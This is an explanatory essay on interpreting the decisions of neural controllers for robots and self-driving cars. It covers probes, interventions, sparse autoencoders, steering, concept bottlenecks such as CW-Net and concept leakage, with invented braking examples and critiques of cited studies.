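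*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) combines the multipliers with a map of the physics and patterns in past data. Its program tests possible reasons in a fixed order, starting with safety limits, and confirms a suspected limit by solving the control problem again without it. A language model then phrases the result. In one case, a greenhouse controller turned on the heating at 07:45 although it was 21.9 °C inside. The program's explanation was that, without heating, the temperature would have fallen to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the 18 °C limit. An attribution over the current measurements can't give this reason, because the controller was acting on a forecast.

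The team scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how closely its meaning and facts matched a human-written reference. In the greenhouse, the method scored 0.478 and LIME 0.311. It also beat LIME in a building's heating and cooling system (0.394 against 0.225) and in a simulated chemical plant (0.406 against 0.356). After the team adjusted the thresholds for deciding which multipliers count as active, the method's scores rose to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the plant. The 0.478 and 0.88 that appear together in the paper's summary come from different systems. The greenhouse's comfort limits are penalties in the objective, so they have no multipliers and no threshold to adjust.

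However, seven experts rated the explanations' accuracy at 3.29 out of 5 on average and hardly agreed with one another. The program also sometimes attributed an action to a present condition when the forecast had caused it. Naagarajan and colleagues report that such errors reached 45% in the greenhouse, which is a serious weakness in a method designed to explain actions taken in advance.

The method needs access to the optimisation problem, so it can't explain a network that goes straight from inputs to actions. Some designs combine a network with an optimiser. In the reactor study by Beja-Battais and colleagues, the network could supply a starting guess while the expert program computed the final action, and Lab2Car optimises a path that a planner proposes. In such a design, an engineer can check which limit in the optimisation determined the final path. But explaining why the network proposed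 the original path, or why the perception system reported an obstacle beside it, still requires knowing what happened inside those networks.

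## Explaining a decision held in a high-dimensional internal representation

For any action of a neural network, a complete explanation already exists. It consists of the inputs, the weights and every number that the network computed on the way to its output. In many current networks, each layer adds something to the list of numbers it receives:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the internal representation after layer i, and fᵢ is the next layer's calculation. Anyone with the weights can repeat the steps and get the same action, so this explanation is perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it in this form.

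The robot model π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, shows how large a controller's internal representation can be. It has about 3 billion weights. One part processes the camera images and the instruction, and another, the action expert, computes the next 50 movements. Each of the action expert's 18 layers uses 1,024 numbers per movement, so one pass produces about 920,000 numbers. The model makes several passes for each batch of movements.

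A usable explanation of a controller's decision has to be much shorter than the internal representation that holds the decision. It is hard to know what the numbers in that representation stand for, which of them affected the action, and how much the explanation leaves out.

### Why a single number rarely has a meaning

A single number in a layer usually doesn't stand for one thing, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead, because a network represents far more things than a layer has numbers. Researchers call this superposition.

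Suppose a layer has only two numbers, but the controller has to represent a close vehicle, a cyclist and a wet road. Training could give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

- close vehicle: (1, 0)
- cyclist: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wet road: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first number is −0.5, there could be a cyclist or a wet road, and the later layers need both numbers to tell which. A later layer can detect the cyclist by multiplying each number in the representation by the corresponding number in the cyclist's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for a cyclist and −0.5 for either of the other two, and the layer can set negative results to zero. When a cyclist and a wet road are both present, the representation is (−1, 0) and the result for each is only 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0). This method works well only if few things are present at once, which is usually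 true of a long list of things that might appear on a road.

The meaning of a high-dimensional internal representation is in directions, which are particular combinations of its numbers. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to name individual neurons and numbers in a robot policy by a fixed rule, but none of the names held up on new runs.

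### Probes show that information is present

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity y from the internal representation:

y ≈ w·h + b

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the procedure for π0.5. The researchers feed recorded robot runs through the network, save each layer's numbers, pair them with the correct value of y, and fit w and b. An engineer should then test the formula on runs left out of the fitting, since a formula with a thousand adjustable weights can match a small data set by chance.

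For the car behind the stopped lorry, y could be the distance between them. If a probe recovers that distance to within a metre on new drives, the network has registered the lorry. But the probe doesn't show that the braking depended on the distance, because the engineer built the probe's formula and the network's later layers may compute nothing like it.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that information present in a model's internal representation may have little effect on its actions. They studied five vision-language-action models, mostly on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In every model, a probe identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet on the same set of tasks, giving an empty instruction reduced one model's success rate only from 100% to 96%, while another's fell from 89.2% to 0%. When they told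 π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

They also used probes to locate a fault. These models often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. Another team had attributed this failure in π0.5 to the part that processes images. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes found the information intact there, with over 99% accuracy, so the fault must lie in the later part that produces movements. This is a sensible way to narrow down a fault, but the 99% in their main results is for identifying the type of instruction. A network could represent the instruction perfectly and still get the object's position wrong, so a probe for position would be better evidence.

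### Interventions show that the action depends on it

To find out whether an action depends on some information, an engineer has to change that information inside the network and see whether the action changes. A common method is to copy part of the representation from another run into the current one and let the network continue.

In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) applied both tests to Octo-Small, a robot model that receives the current and previous camera images. A probe recovered a fair amount of the previous image (R² reached 0.40, where 1 is perfect). Liao and Cao then replaced the numbers for the previous image with numbers from an unrelated run. This replacement had a significantly larger effect than under normal conditions when they blacked out the current image completely, but not when they blurred it or covered part of it. From layer 6 onwards, even a complete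 blackout made no detectable difference, although the probe still worked through the final layers.

The reason was that the previous image contained almost nothing that the current one did not. Someone with only the probe result might have attributed a movement to what the robot had seen a moment earlier, and would probably have been wrong. The result also didn't carry over to a second model, CronusVLA, whose reliance on earlier images fell during a blackout instead of rising.

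In a larger intervention, Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task, then wrote them over the expert's activations while the model faced a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. A real arm did so in 44 of 52 trials, compared with none of 49 without the intervention. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to that position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates.

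This conclusion seems too strong. The experiment overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every step, and the movement commands come almost directly from those activations. Overwriting them is close to replaying the recorded commands, which would send the arm to the old position in any network. Without the intervention, the same arm went to the moved object. The experiment shows that the last layers determine the movement, but it is weak evidence that the network normally ignores the object's position. An intervention is more informative if it changes only the information in question.

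### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and targeted interventions require someone to guess in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidates. It is a second network that rewrites the representation h as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each feature i has a direction uᵢ and a strength αᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The reconstruction is

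ĥ = c + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

where c is a constant, and training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises whatever the reconstruction misses, and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions drop the second term and keep a fixed number of features, such as the 64 strongest. In the two-number example, a good dictionary would contain the three directions, and (−0.5, 0.87) would become "cyclist 1, everything else 0".

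Training does not name the features, so a person usually looks at the moments when a feature is strongest and writes down what those moments have in common. Ahmed and colleagues use a stricter rule. Before looking at any feature, they fix a list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active and the feature is active in a large enough share of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on runs they did not use to choose it.

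Named features can help distinguish between two causes of the same visible failure. Suppose the gripper closes just short of a bowl. If the network had misjudged the bowl's position, "gripper near the bowl" would probably be active by mistake. If only "gripper about to close" is active, the network closed the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues use named features in a failure alarm. The alarm's score is a weighted sum of these features, so each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. These contributions explain why the alarm went off, but the robot's movement is not a weighted sum of the same features, so it can't be broken down in this way.

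A list of features can also leave out information the controller needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the representation with its reconstruction from the features and let the robot continue. In layer 16 of the model OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the representation's values, yet the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 possible values, so a tiny error can change the choice, and the errors add up over the run. In π0.5, which outputs continuous quantities, success stayed above 95% in every layer they tested. Engineers therefore have to measure how the reconstruction error affects the action, because the size of the error alone is a poor guide to its effect.

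To find features that matter, Jin and colleagues marked the moments when the path of the robot's hand changed, such as when it reached or released an object. They grouped similar moments into recurring events and ranked the features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. Then they switched off the top-ranked features one at a time.

| Where | Success with no change | Event-linked feature off | Random feature off |
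| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part (four layers) | about 97% | 94–96% | about 96% |
| π0.5, action expert (four layers) | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

The ranking clearly finds features that affect behaviour, but they may not be good units for an explanation. Changing the features that Jin and colleagues selected for one task did about as much damage on a different task. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, weakening the top feature reduced success from 99% to 77%, but an equally large change along an ordinary direction of high variation reduced it to 79.5%. When they trained several autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, any two shared at most two of their top five features. A list of the five main features behind an action may therefore depend partly on these starting values.

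### Steering along a feature

Steering sets a feature to a chosen strength while the network runs. Ahmed and colleagues found that, for 12 of 14 motion concepts, holding a single named feature at a high value made OpenVLA's arm move in the named way in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. This is much better evidence that a feature's name is correct than a match between the feature and the motion in recordings.

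*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) had earlier steered robot controllers through their internal representations without using an autoencoder. Part of each layer in these controllers adds up thousands of fixed vectors, weighted according to the input. Because the controllers began as language models, the team could work out which words each vector makes more likely, and select vectors associated with "fast" or "slow". Across ten simulated tasks, activating the "fast" vectors in OpenVLA moved the arm 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" ones.

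They also tested the method on a real arm running the model π0-FAST. The "low" and "slow" lists changed the movements as expected, while "high" and "fast" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm made only the unsteered movements while the team recorded what the steered model would have commanded, so this test does not show how a steered arm would behave in a closed loop. When Jin and colleagues later tried the method with "red" and "yellow" on π0.5, the results overlapped with those from random lists.

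For an explanation, steering has a more basic limitation. It shows that a feature can change an action, while the person asking wants to know whether it did. Forcing a feature far above its usual strength may also put the network in a state that it would never reach by itself. A better test removes only what the feature contributed at the moment in question:

h′ = h − αᵢuᵢ

This leaves everything else unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder missed. The test can still overlook a cause. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried. As in the example of the red light and the pedestrian, this was probably because another cause remained, here other features that represented the same concept.

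### Features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is a single direction. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) questions this assumption, because quantities such as a gripper's position vary smoothly and may trace out a curve in the representation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers the curve with many features, each active on one stretch, so an explanation might list three seemingly unrelated features for one quantity, the gripper's position.

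The paper's alternative represents each feature with a small vector, usually of three numbers. The vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which position or variety of the feature it is. One version also weights the reconstruction error by its effect on the predicted action. This version reconstructs the internal representation less accurately but preserves the actions better, which addresses the problem Jin and colleagues found in OpenVLA.

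In one test, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited a few features so that it would take another object instead. The robot completed the redirected task in 56 of 60 trials when they edited blocks and in 45 of 60 when they edited ordinary features. Ordinary features did better when the edit changed where the network located each object. They reproduced 97% of the effect of replacing the whole representation, compared with 85% to 88% for blocks, but this took about twice as many features as with blocks.

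The paper also connects a feature to training data. One block was active when a robot recovered from a missed grasp. The researchers retrained the model without the movement targets in the 1.4% of the data where this block was active, then closed the gripper by hand during a task. According to the paper's table, the robot took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen the gripper, up from 3.1 seconds (the text gives 14.3 and 1.9). When the researchers instead used an influence estimate to select the same amount of data, the average was 5.7 seconds. Because they retrained the network, this is better evidence about the cause of a behaviour than an influence score alone.

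### Accounting for one braking command

An invented example shows what these tools allow an engineer to say. A car's network commands 2.0 m/s² of braking. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the command is a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, with weights r, and that constant terms cancel out. The contributions then add up exactly:

braking = Σᵢ αᵢ(r·uᵢ) + r·(h − ĥ)

The last term is the reconstruction error, measured by its effect on braking. Forty features are active, and five have names that passed tests on new drives.

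| Part of the account | Contribution (m/s²) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle ahead is close | 0.5 | 25% |
| Closing fast | 0.3 | 15% |
| Cyclist near the lane | 0.2 | 10% |
| Wet road | 0.2 | 10% |
| Green light | −0.1 | −5% |
| Five named features together | 1.1 | 55% |
| Thirty-five unnamed features | 0.5 | 25% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.4 | 20% |
| Total | 2.0 | 100% |

The engineer can say that the named features supplied 1.1 of the 2.0 m/s², and that "vehicle ahead is close" contributed the most of the five. If that feature alone had been inactive, the command would have been 1.5 m/s². Removing the vehicle itself would probably change other features too, so to find out what the car would have done without a vehicle ahead, the engineer has to erase the vehicle from the recording and re-run the network.

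The engineer can't say that the vehicle was the main reason for the braking. The unnamed features add up to 0.5, but that total could consist of contributions totalling +1.2 and −0.7, and one feature might supply 0.6 by itself. The report should therefore give the largest unnamed contribution as well as the total. Rescaling the named features to add up to 100% would also be misleading, because the close vehicle would appear to account for 45% of the braking instead of 25%, and readers wouldn't see that some of the braking is unexplained.

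How much the unexplained 45% matters depends on the question. If a passenger asks why the car braked harder than 1.5 m/s², the named features are not enough to explain it, because they account for only 1.1 m/s². If she asks why it braked at all, either the named features or the unexplained 0.9 m/s² would have been enough on its own. A fair report might read: "Features linked to a close vehicle, fast closing, a cyclist and a wet road contributed 1.2 m/s² of braking, and one linked to a green light reduced it by 0.1 m/s². We have not identified what produced the other 0.9 m/s²."

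The engineer can still investigate the unexplained part. If it is usually about 0.1 m/s² when the car brakes and was 0.9 m/s² this time, something unusual happened that the names don't cover, and this could be the most important fact in the report. Erasing objects from the recording one at a time may show which of them the unexplained part depends on. Its duration matters too, since an unexplained 0.9 m/s² that lasts two seconds takes 1.8 m/s off the car's speed.

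In a real network, most features are in earlier layers and the layers after them are nonlinear, so the contributions depend on the method and the baseline, as they do for inputs. The contributions may not add up to 2.0, in which case the report has to state the discrepancy.

### Four ways to respond

The engineer could give people the shortened account and state its error. This suits another engineer, who mainly needs an idea to test and loses only an afternoon if the idea is wrong. It is riskier for an accident investigator, because the fault may be in the missing part. No fixed percentage makes an account good enough, since even an unexplained 45% is harmless if it couldn't change the answer. An unexplained 5% is serious if it made the car brake too hard for the car behind to stop in time. Given Jin and colleagues' findings on random starting values, the engineer should also repeat the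 analysis with a second autoencoder and report only the findings that both analyses support.

Another option is to prove a property of the controller's behaviour and give that instead of a reason, for example that the controller brakes at 3 m/s² or more whenever the gap is below 20 metres and the closing speed is above 5 m/s. Whether the property holds doesn't depend on what the features mean, and a proof of it is more useful to a certifier than a list of features. But such proofs are still impractical for camera-based networks, and nobody knows how to write "there is a cyclist ahead" as a condition on pixels. Testing is a weaker substitute. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1% (with 95% confidence), but only for situations like those tested. An injured cyclist who learns this rate still doesn't know why the car failed to brake for her.

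The manufacturer could also redesign the controller to use a readable policy, as Rudin recommends, to make the network decide through named concepts, or to let an optimiser with explicit limits make the final choice. This is the only response that removes the source of the problem, but it can't explain what the old controller has already done. Redesign makes most sense before deployment, when a manufacturer can foresee that people will need reasons and can measure how much the change would reduce performance.

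Finally, the engineer could admit that nobody can give an adequate reason. After a serious accident, this may be the only honest answer about the network's internal computation, and it is better than a plausible but unsupported story about a traffic cone. But it could also become an excuse, because a company that records and investigates little could make this admission sooner than a careful one. The engineer should therefore also present the available evidence, including the timeline, the changes that would have altered the action, and the analyses that failed. If the people affected by an action need a reason for it and the manufacturer can't provide one, that is an argument against using the controller for that purpose.

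An injured person will probably need a combination of these that includes the parts of the shortened account that passed testing and a plain admission about the rest.

### Are human reasons any better?

A manufacturer might object that this asks more of a network than we ask of people. A driver who says "I braked because the lorry was close" is also giving a shortened account, and nobody asks for the complete one, which would describe the activity of billions of brain cells. Psychologists have found that people can sincerely explain a choice with reasons that had little to do with it.

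The objection is right that brevity alone doesn't make an account bad, but a driver's reason has advantages that a list of features lacks. We know what she means by "lorry", and we can ask her whether she would have braked for a cyclist or on a dry road. We also know roughly what her account leaves out, because other people's eyesight, attention and habits resemble our own. The missing 0.9 m/s² in the example could come from a shadow, a poster of a pedestrian or a quirk of the training data that no human driver would share. After a serious crash, investigators also check the driver's reason against skid marks, phone records and witnesses.

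An engineer can put a network back in exactly the same situation to test the reason given for its action. If the stated reason for braking is that the lorry was close, the network should brake less when the engineer only moves the lorry further away, and should brake similarly when the engineer only changes the lorry's colour. Such a direct test is rarely possible with a driver's reason, but since it is possible with a network's, it seems fair to require one before accepting a short reason from a network.

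## Making a controller decide through named concepts

A sparse autoencoder's features get their names after training, and many never get one. With a concept bottleneck, the engineer chooses the names first and builds the network so that it must compute those named quantities and calculate the action from them alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the usual definition in two steps:

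ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The concept encoder g turns the input x into a short list of predicted concepts ĉ, and the head f turns that list into the output ŷ, which for a controller is the action. A concept can be a yes-or-no matter such as "close to cyclist" or a quantity such as the gap in metres. Training needs examples labelled with the correct concepts, and a common method minimises two errors together:

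L = (error in the action) + λ Σₖ (error in concept k)

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Suppose a planner scores two paths by adding up three concept values with fixed weights. These numbers are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Keep going | Stop | Effect on the lead of "stop" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making progress | +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +1.4 |
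| Close to cyclist | −3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score | | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The car stops because "approaching stopped vehicle" outweighs the lost progress, and the cyclist concept makes no difference. An engineer can test this by lowering the stopped-vehicle value for the first path. At any value below 0.5, the car would keep going. Unlike the explanation of a braking command built from a sparse autoencoder's features, this one has no unnamed features or reconstruction error, so the concepts fully account for the choice. This does not establish that each value measures the concept it is named after.

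### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a bottleneck to an existing planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, researchers from MIT and Motional, described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026 with different user studies, so its results should not be confused with the preprint's.

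In simplified notation, the network handles each candidate path τⱼ in three steps and then picks one:

zⱼ = E(x, τⱼ)
cⱼ = g(zⱼ)
rⱼ = R(cⱼ)
chosen path = the one with the largest rⱼ

E is the original planner's encoder, which computes the internal representation z. The team kept its weights fixed. The concept classifier g computes a value for each concept from z, and a new reward layer R calculates the path's score from those values.

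MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the team trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's choices. The article's statement that this leaves the original model unaltered is true only of the encoder. The last stage is new, so a car running CW-Net has a slightly different policy from one running the original planner.

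Deciding through named concepts seems to reduce driving performance only slightly. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) says that CW-Net came within 1% of leading planners on driving benchmarks, and that the tests used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. As with a surrogate's fidelity, a small average difference can hide different choices at critical moments.

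The concept classifier did much worse. In the preprint, its accuracy was 54%. Its recall was 77%, so it found about three-quarters of the cases where a concept applied, but its precision was 23%, so about three-quarters of its detections were false alarms. A single concept with exactly these three figures would be present about 16% of the time, and a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time. For the bicycle concept, the preprint gives a precision of 0.00, so the classifier made essentially no correct detections of bicycles in the test data.

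### Three road tests

In the first test, which involved parked vehicles, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up point, and the display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle". According to Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report on the *Nature* version, the driver then changed the car's position relative to the parked vehicles. The value fell and the car drove on.

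The display gave the driver an idea that worked. But in the preprint, this test used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the original planner drove the car and the concept classifier only read the planner's representation. The concepts had no effect on the car's path, so they were probes of the kind described in the last section. Moving the car could have changed the concept value and the planner's decision separately. The test therefore supports the claim that the display helps people predict the car's actions, but it provides little evidence about whether the concepts cause them.

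In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no such vehicle. Tomov says the planner was hallucinating one because of its training data, and that the explanation helped the team understand the fault and eventually fix it.

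Removing the cone is a proper counterfactual test, and it shows that the cone was not necessary for the stop. It doesn't show that the phantom vehicle caused the stop, because any other explanation that leaves out the cone also fits the result. With a bottleneck, an engineer can check this directly by re-running the moment with the stopped-vehicle value set to zero for every path and seeing whether the car continues. Even if it does, the engineer still has to find out what at that spot made the encoder detect a stopped vehicle.

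In the third and most serious test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the driver concluded that it had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist. A backup braking system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

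MIT News says that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains more precisely that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to take cyclists as input. It adds that the display gave a reason for caution, while investigators later found the backup system's role. CW-Net could not have shown that role by itself because the backup system acts after the planner.

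The low value was also weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier with a precision of 0.00 for bicycles would give unreliable values for a cyclist whatever the planner was doing. Both problems probably had the same source, since a classifier that reads a frozen representation can't find cyclists that the encoder never received. An engineer who looked at the test results for each concept could have discovered the gap before anybody drove towards a cyclist. The most useful lesson from the bicycle result may be that when a concept is easy to see in the scene but no classifier can recover it from the planner's representation, engineers should check whether the planner receives it at all.

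### What the user studies measured

The preprint reports an online study with 120 people that tested whether the explanations improve understanding of the car. The average scores were 3.37 and 5.46, a difference that Kenny and colleagues count in favour of the explanations. The effect is very large (d = 1.58), meaning the averages are 1.58 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a random score from the higher set beats a random score from the lower set about 87% of the time.

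It can't be applied to the *Nature* version, which reports different studies. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 people who passed attention checks. This comparison is a useful control because any extra information might help people predict what a car will do. The concept explanations improved predictions, including in surprising situations, and Centrum.cz reports that they helped most where the car's behaviour went against people's first guess.

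A human was driving the car when the team recorded the public-road scenes for the 99-person study. The planner's choices didn't affect what the car met next, so the study can't show how well people would anticipate the planner in a closed loop. The study also didn't test whether explanations lead to fewer crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. An operator with a few seconds to take over may not have that time. The tests so far suggest that CW-Net is more useful to a test driver who passes the same spot repeatedly and to an engineer who reads the records afterwards.

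### What "causally faithful" covers

MIT and Motional call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. Tomov reasons that the final stage bases its output only on the concepts, so if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the display can show which one.

In the version where the concepts feed the reward layer, the design guarantees that the same concept values always give the same scores, and anyone with the layer's weights can calculate how changing a value changes the scores. None of the driving models that write out their reasoning has this guarantee. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the planned path barely depended on the written reasoning.

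But the display shows every concept's value, and the concept with the largest value may not have determined the choice. In the invented table above, "making progress" had the highest value for the path the planner rejected. To find the deciding concept, the engineer has to compare the chosen path with a particular alternative and include the weights. The engineer therefore still has to choose a baseline, though this is far easier with a dozen concepts than with pixels.

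The method also doesn't explain why a concept was activated. The same encoder as before turns camera and lidar data into "approaching stopped vehicle", and it produced the phantom vehicle near the cone. A passenger who is told that the car braked for a stopped vehicle learns what the planner computed, which is valuable when there was no such vehicle, but not why the planner computed it.

A further weakness is that the name on a concept may not describe everything its value contains.

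### When a concept carries more than its name says

Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a braking controller has only one concept, "close to cyclist", but good driving also requires light braking on wet roads. The head calculates braking as 5ĉ − 0.5.

| Situation | True value | Predicted value ĉ | Braking (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist | 1 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
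| No cyclist, wet road | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| No cyclist, dry road | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

If we count anything above 0.5 as "yes", the "close to cyclist" concept is right every time. But during training, the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 has come to encode whether the road is wet. On a wet road the car brakes gently and the display reads "close to cyclist, 30%", which a driver would take as mild uncertainty about a cyclist. The explanation is causally faithful in Tomov's sense, because the braking follows from the concept value, but it is misleading. An engineer who corrects the 0.3 to 0 because there is no cyclist also unknowingly removes the wet-road braking.

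*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that an image classifier improved its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It warns that such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly lower the model's performance.

One way to measure leakage is to ask how much the predicted concept reveals about the output beyond what the true concept would reveal. In outline:

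leakage of concept k = I(ĉₖ; y) − I(cₖ; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the situations in the braking example have a cyclist, a quarter have no cyclist and a wet road, and a quarter have neither. The true concept then carries 1 bit about the braking and the predicted one carries 1.5 bits, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

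*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed a measure of this kind for four designs, along with a second measure of how much more information the predicted concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do. A score of zero means there is no leakage.

| Design | What it passes on | Leakage about the output | Leakage between concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard bottleneck | One number per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
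| Concept embedding model | A vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | A score for how well concepts and output fit together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The richer designs leaked roughly twice as much as the standard one, as we would expect when each concept has more room for other information. The energy-based model had the lowest leakage, near zero, which *Measuring What Matters* explains is because it predicts the output from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore meaningful only if someone has also shown that the output depends on the concepts. The comparison used one training run per design, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

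The figures also depend on the measuring tool. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own information measure on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked. The measure followed the trends in leakage, but its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information. They leave real data sets mostly to future work.

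*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a test that needs no estimate of information. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the correct output, weakest first. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. A driving team could use this test on a planner like Motional's. If the predicted values of concepts that have little to do with braking forecast the braking better than the true values do, they contain information that the display doesn't show.

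Neither MIT's nor Motional's account includes a leakage measurement for CW-Net, but the preprint's results suggest one is needed. The reward layer receives only concept values, and about three-quarters of the concept detections are false, yet CW-Net still drives about as well as leading planners. Leakage would explain this, because training CW-Net to copy the original planner encourages the concept values to carry any information that helps it do so, whatever the concepts are called. But the result could also arise without leakage, since a value can be useful to the reward layer even when it falls on the wrong side of a yes-or-no threshold, and driving benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to reveal bad concepts. Only a measurement on the planner itself can distinguish between these explanations.

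### Attempts at a cure

The simplest fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. In the braking example, 0.3 and 0.1 both become 0, so the head can no longer use the difference to infer the state of the road. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised limit on information. The network can still signal a wet road by outputting "cyclist" when no cyclist is present, but this is now an error in the concept, which an engineer can find by checking the labels. With a classifier that has 54% accuracy, the engineer would have a great many such errors to check.

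A more principled version adds the limit to the training. The general form, known as the information bottleneck, maximises

I(zₖ; cₖ) − β I(zₖ; x)

where zₖ is the part of the representation that belongs to concept k. The first term rewards it for containing the concept, the second penalises it for containing anything about the input, and β sets the balance. Whatever is in zₖ but irrelevant to the concept only adds to the penalty, so training tends to remove it.

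Both fixes for leakage remove information that the controller was using. The car in the example no longer brakes on wet roads until engineers add "wet road" to the list of concepts. Without leakage, the controller's performance is limited by that list. Engineers can probably write an adequate list for a plant with a few dozen sensors. For public roads, they would have to name everything that should affect the driving, including things nobody has thought of yet, so a planner that performs well with a short list may be relying on leakage.

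### Reserving parts of the representation for physical variables

The reactor controller by Beja-Battais and colleagues avoids some of this by controlling what each part of the network can receive. Its inputs fall into three groups. The slow variables x are 14 numbers for iodine, xenon and boron in the core, the fast variables z are eight numbers for heat, power and the position of the control rods, and the external variables w are 30 numbers such as the power demand, which the operator knows in advance. Each group has its own encoder φ, and a final network π combines the results:

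u = π(φₓ(x), φ_z(z), φ_w(w))

Here u is the rate at which the controller adds boron or dilutes it. The three blocks have 14, 12 and 38 numbers, 64 in all.

The numbers inside a block have no names, so this explanation is coarser than a concept bottleneck's. But the boundary between blocks doesn't depend on training. The slow block can't contain the present power level because its encoder never receives it. The wiring diagram is enough to establish this, without a penalty term or leakage test. The slow block can still contain traces of past power, which affects iodine and xenon over several hours.

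The team measured how strongly the controller's output responds to each number in the representation, and how strongly each number responds to the physical variables, averaged over many situations, to find out what the controller relies on. Boron concentration and the fast variables accounted for most of the output. This agrees with the physics, because the action changes the boron concentration directly, and both the cost and the safety limit depend on the fast variables. With one shared encoder, the same analysis found that influence was much more diffuse. These results are averages, so they describe the policy and can't explain a particular injection of boron.

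The separation did not make the controller worse. Both networks in the earlier safety comparison had separate blocks, and they stayed inside the limit in 97.8% and 95.3% of runs. The 95.3% network also had to keep the numbers within each block uncorrelated, which should make them easier to read. A network of the same size with a shared representation stayed inside the limit in 94.1% of runs, and one twice as large did so in 92.2%. The best result is too far above the others to come from the choice of simulated runs, but the reported ranges don't cover repeated training, so retrained networks might rank differently. Outside researchers can't check this because the code and the plant simulator are proprietary.

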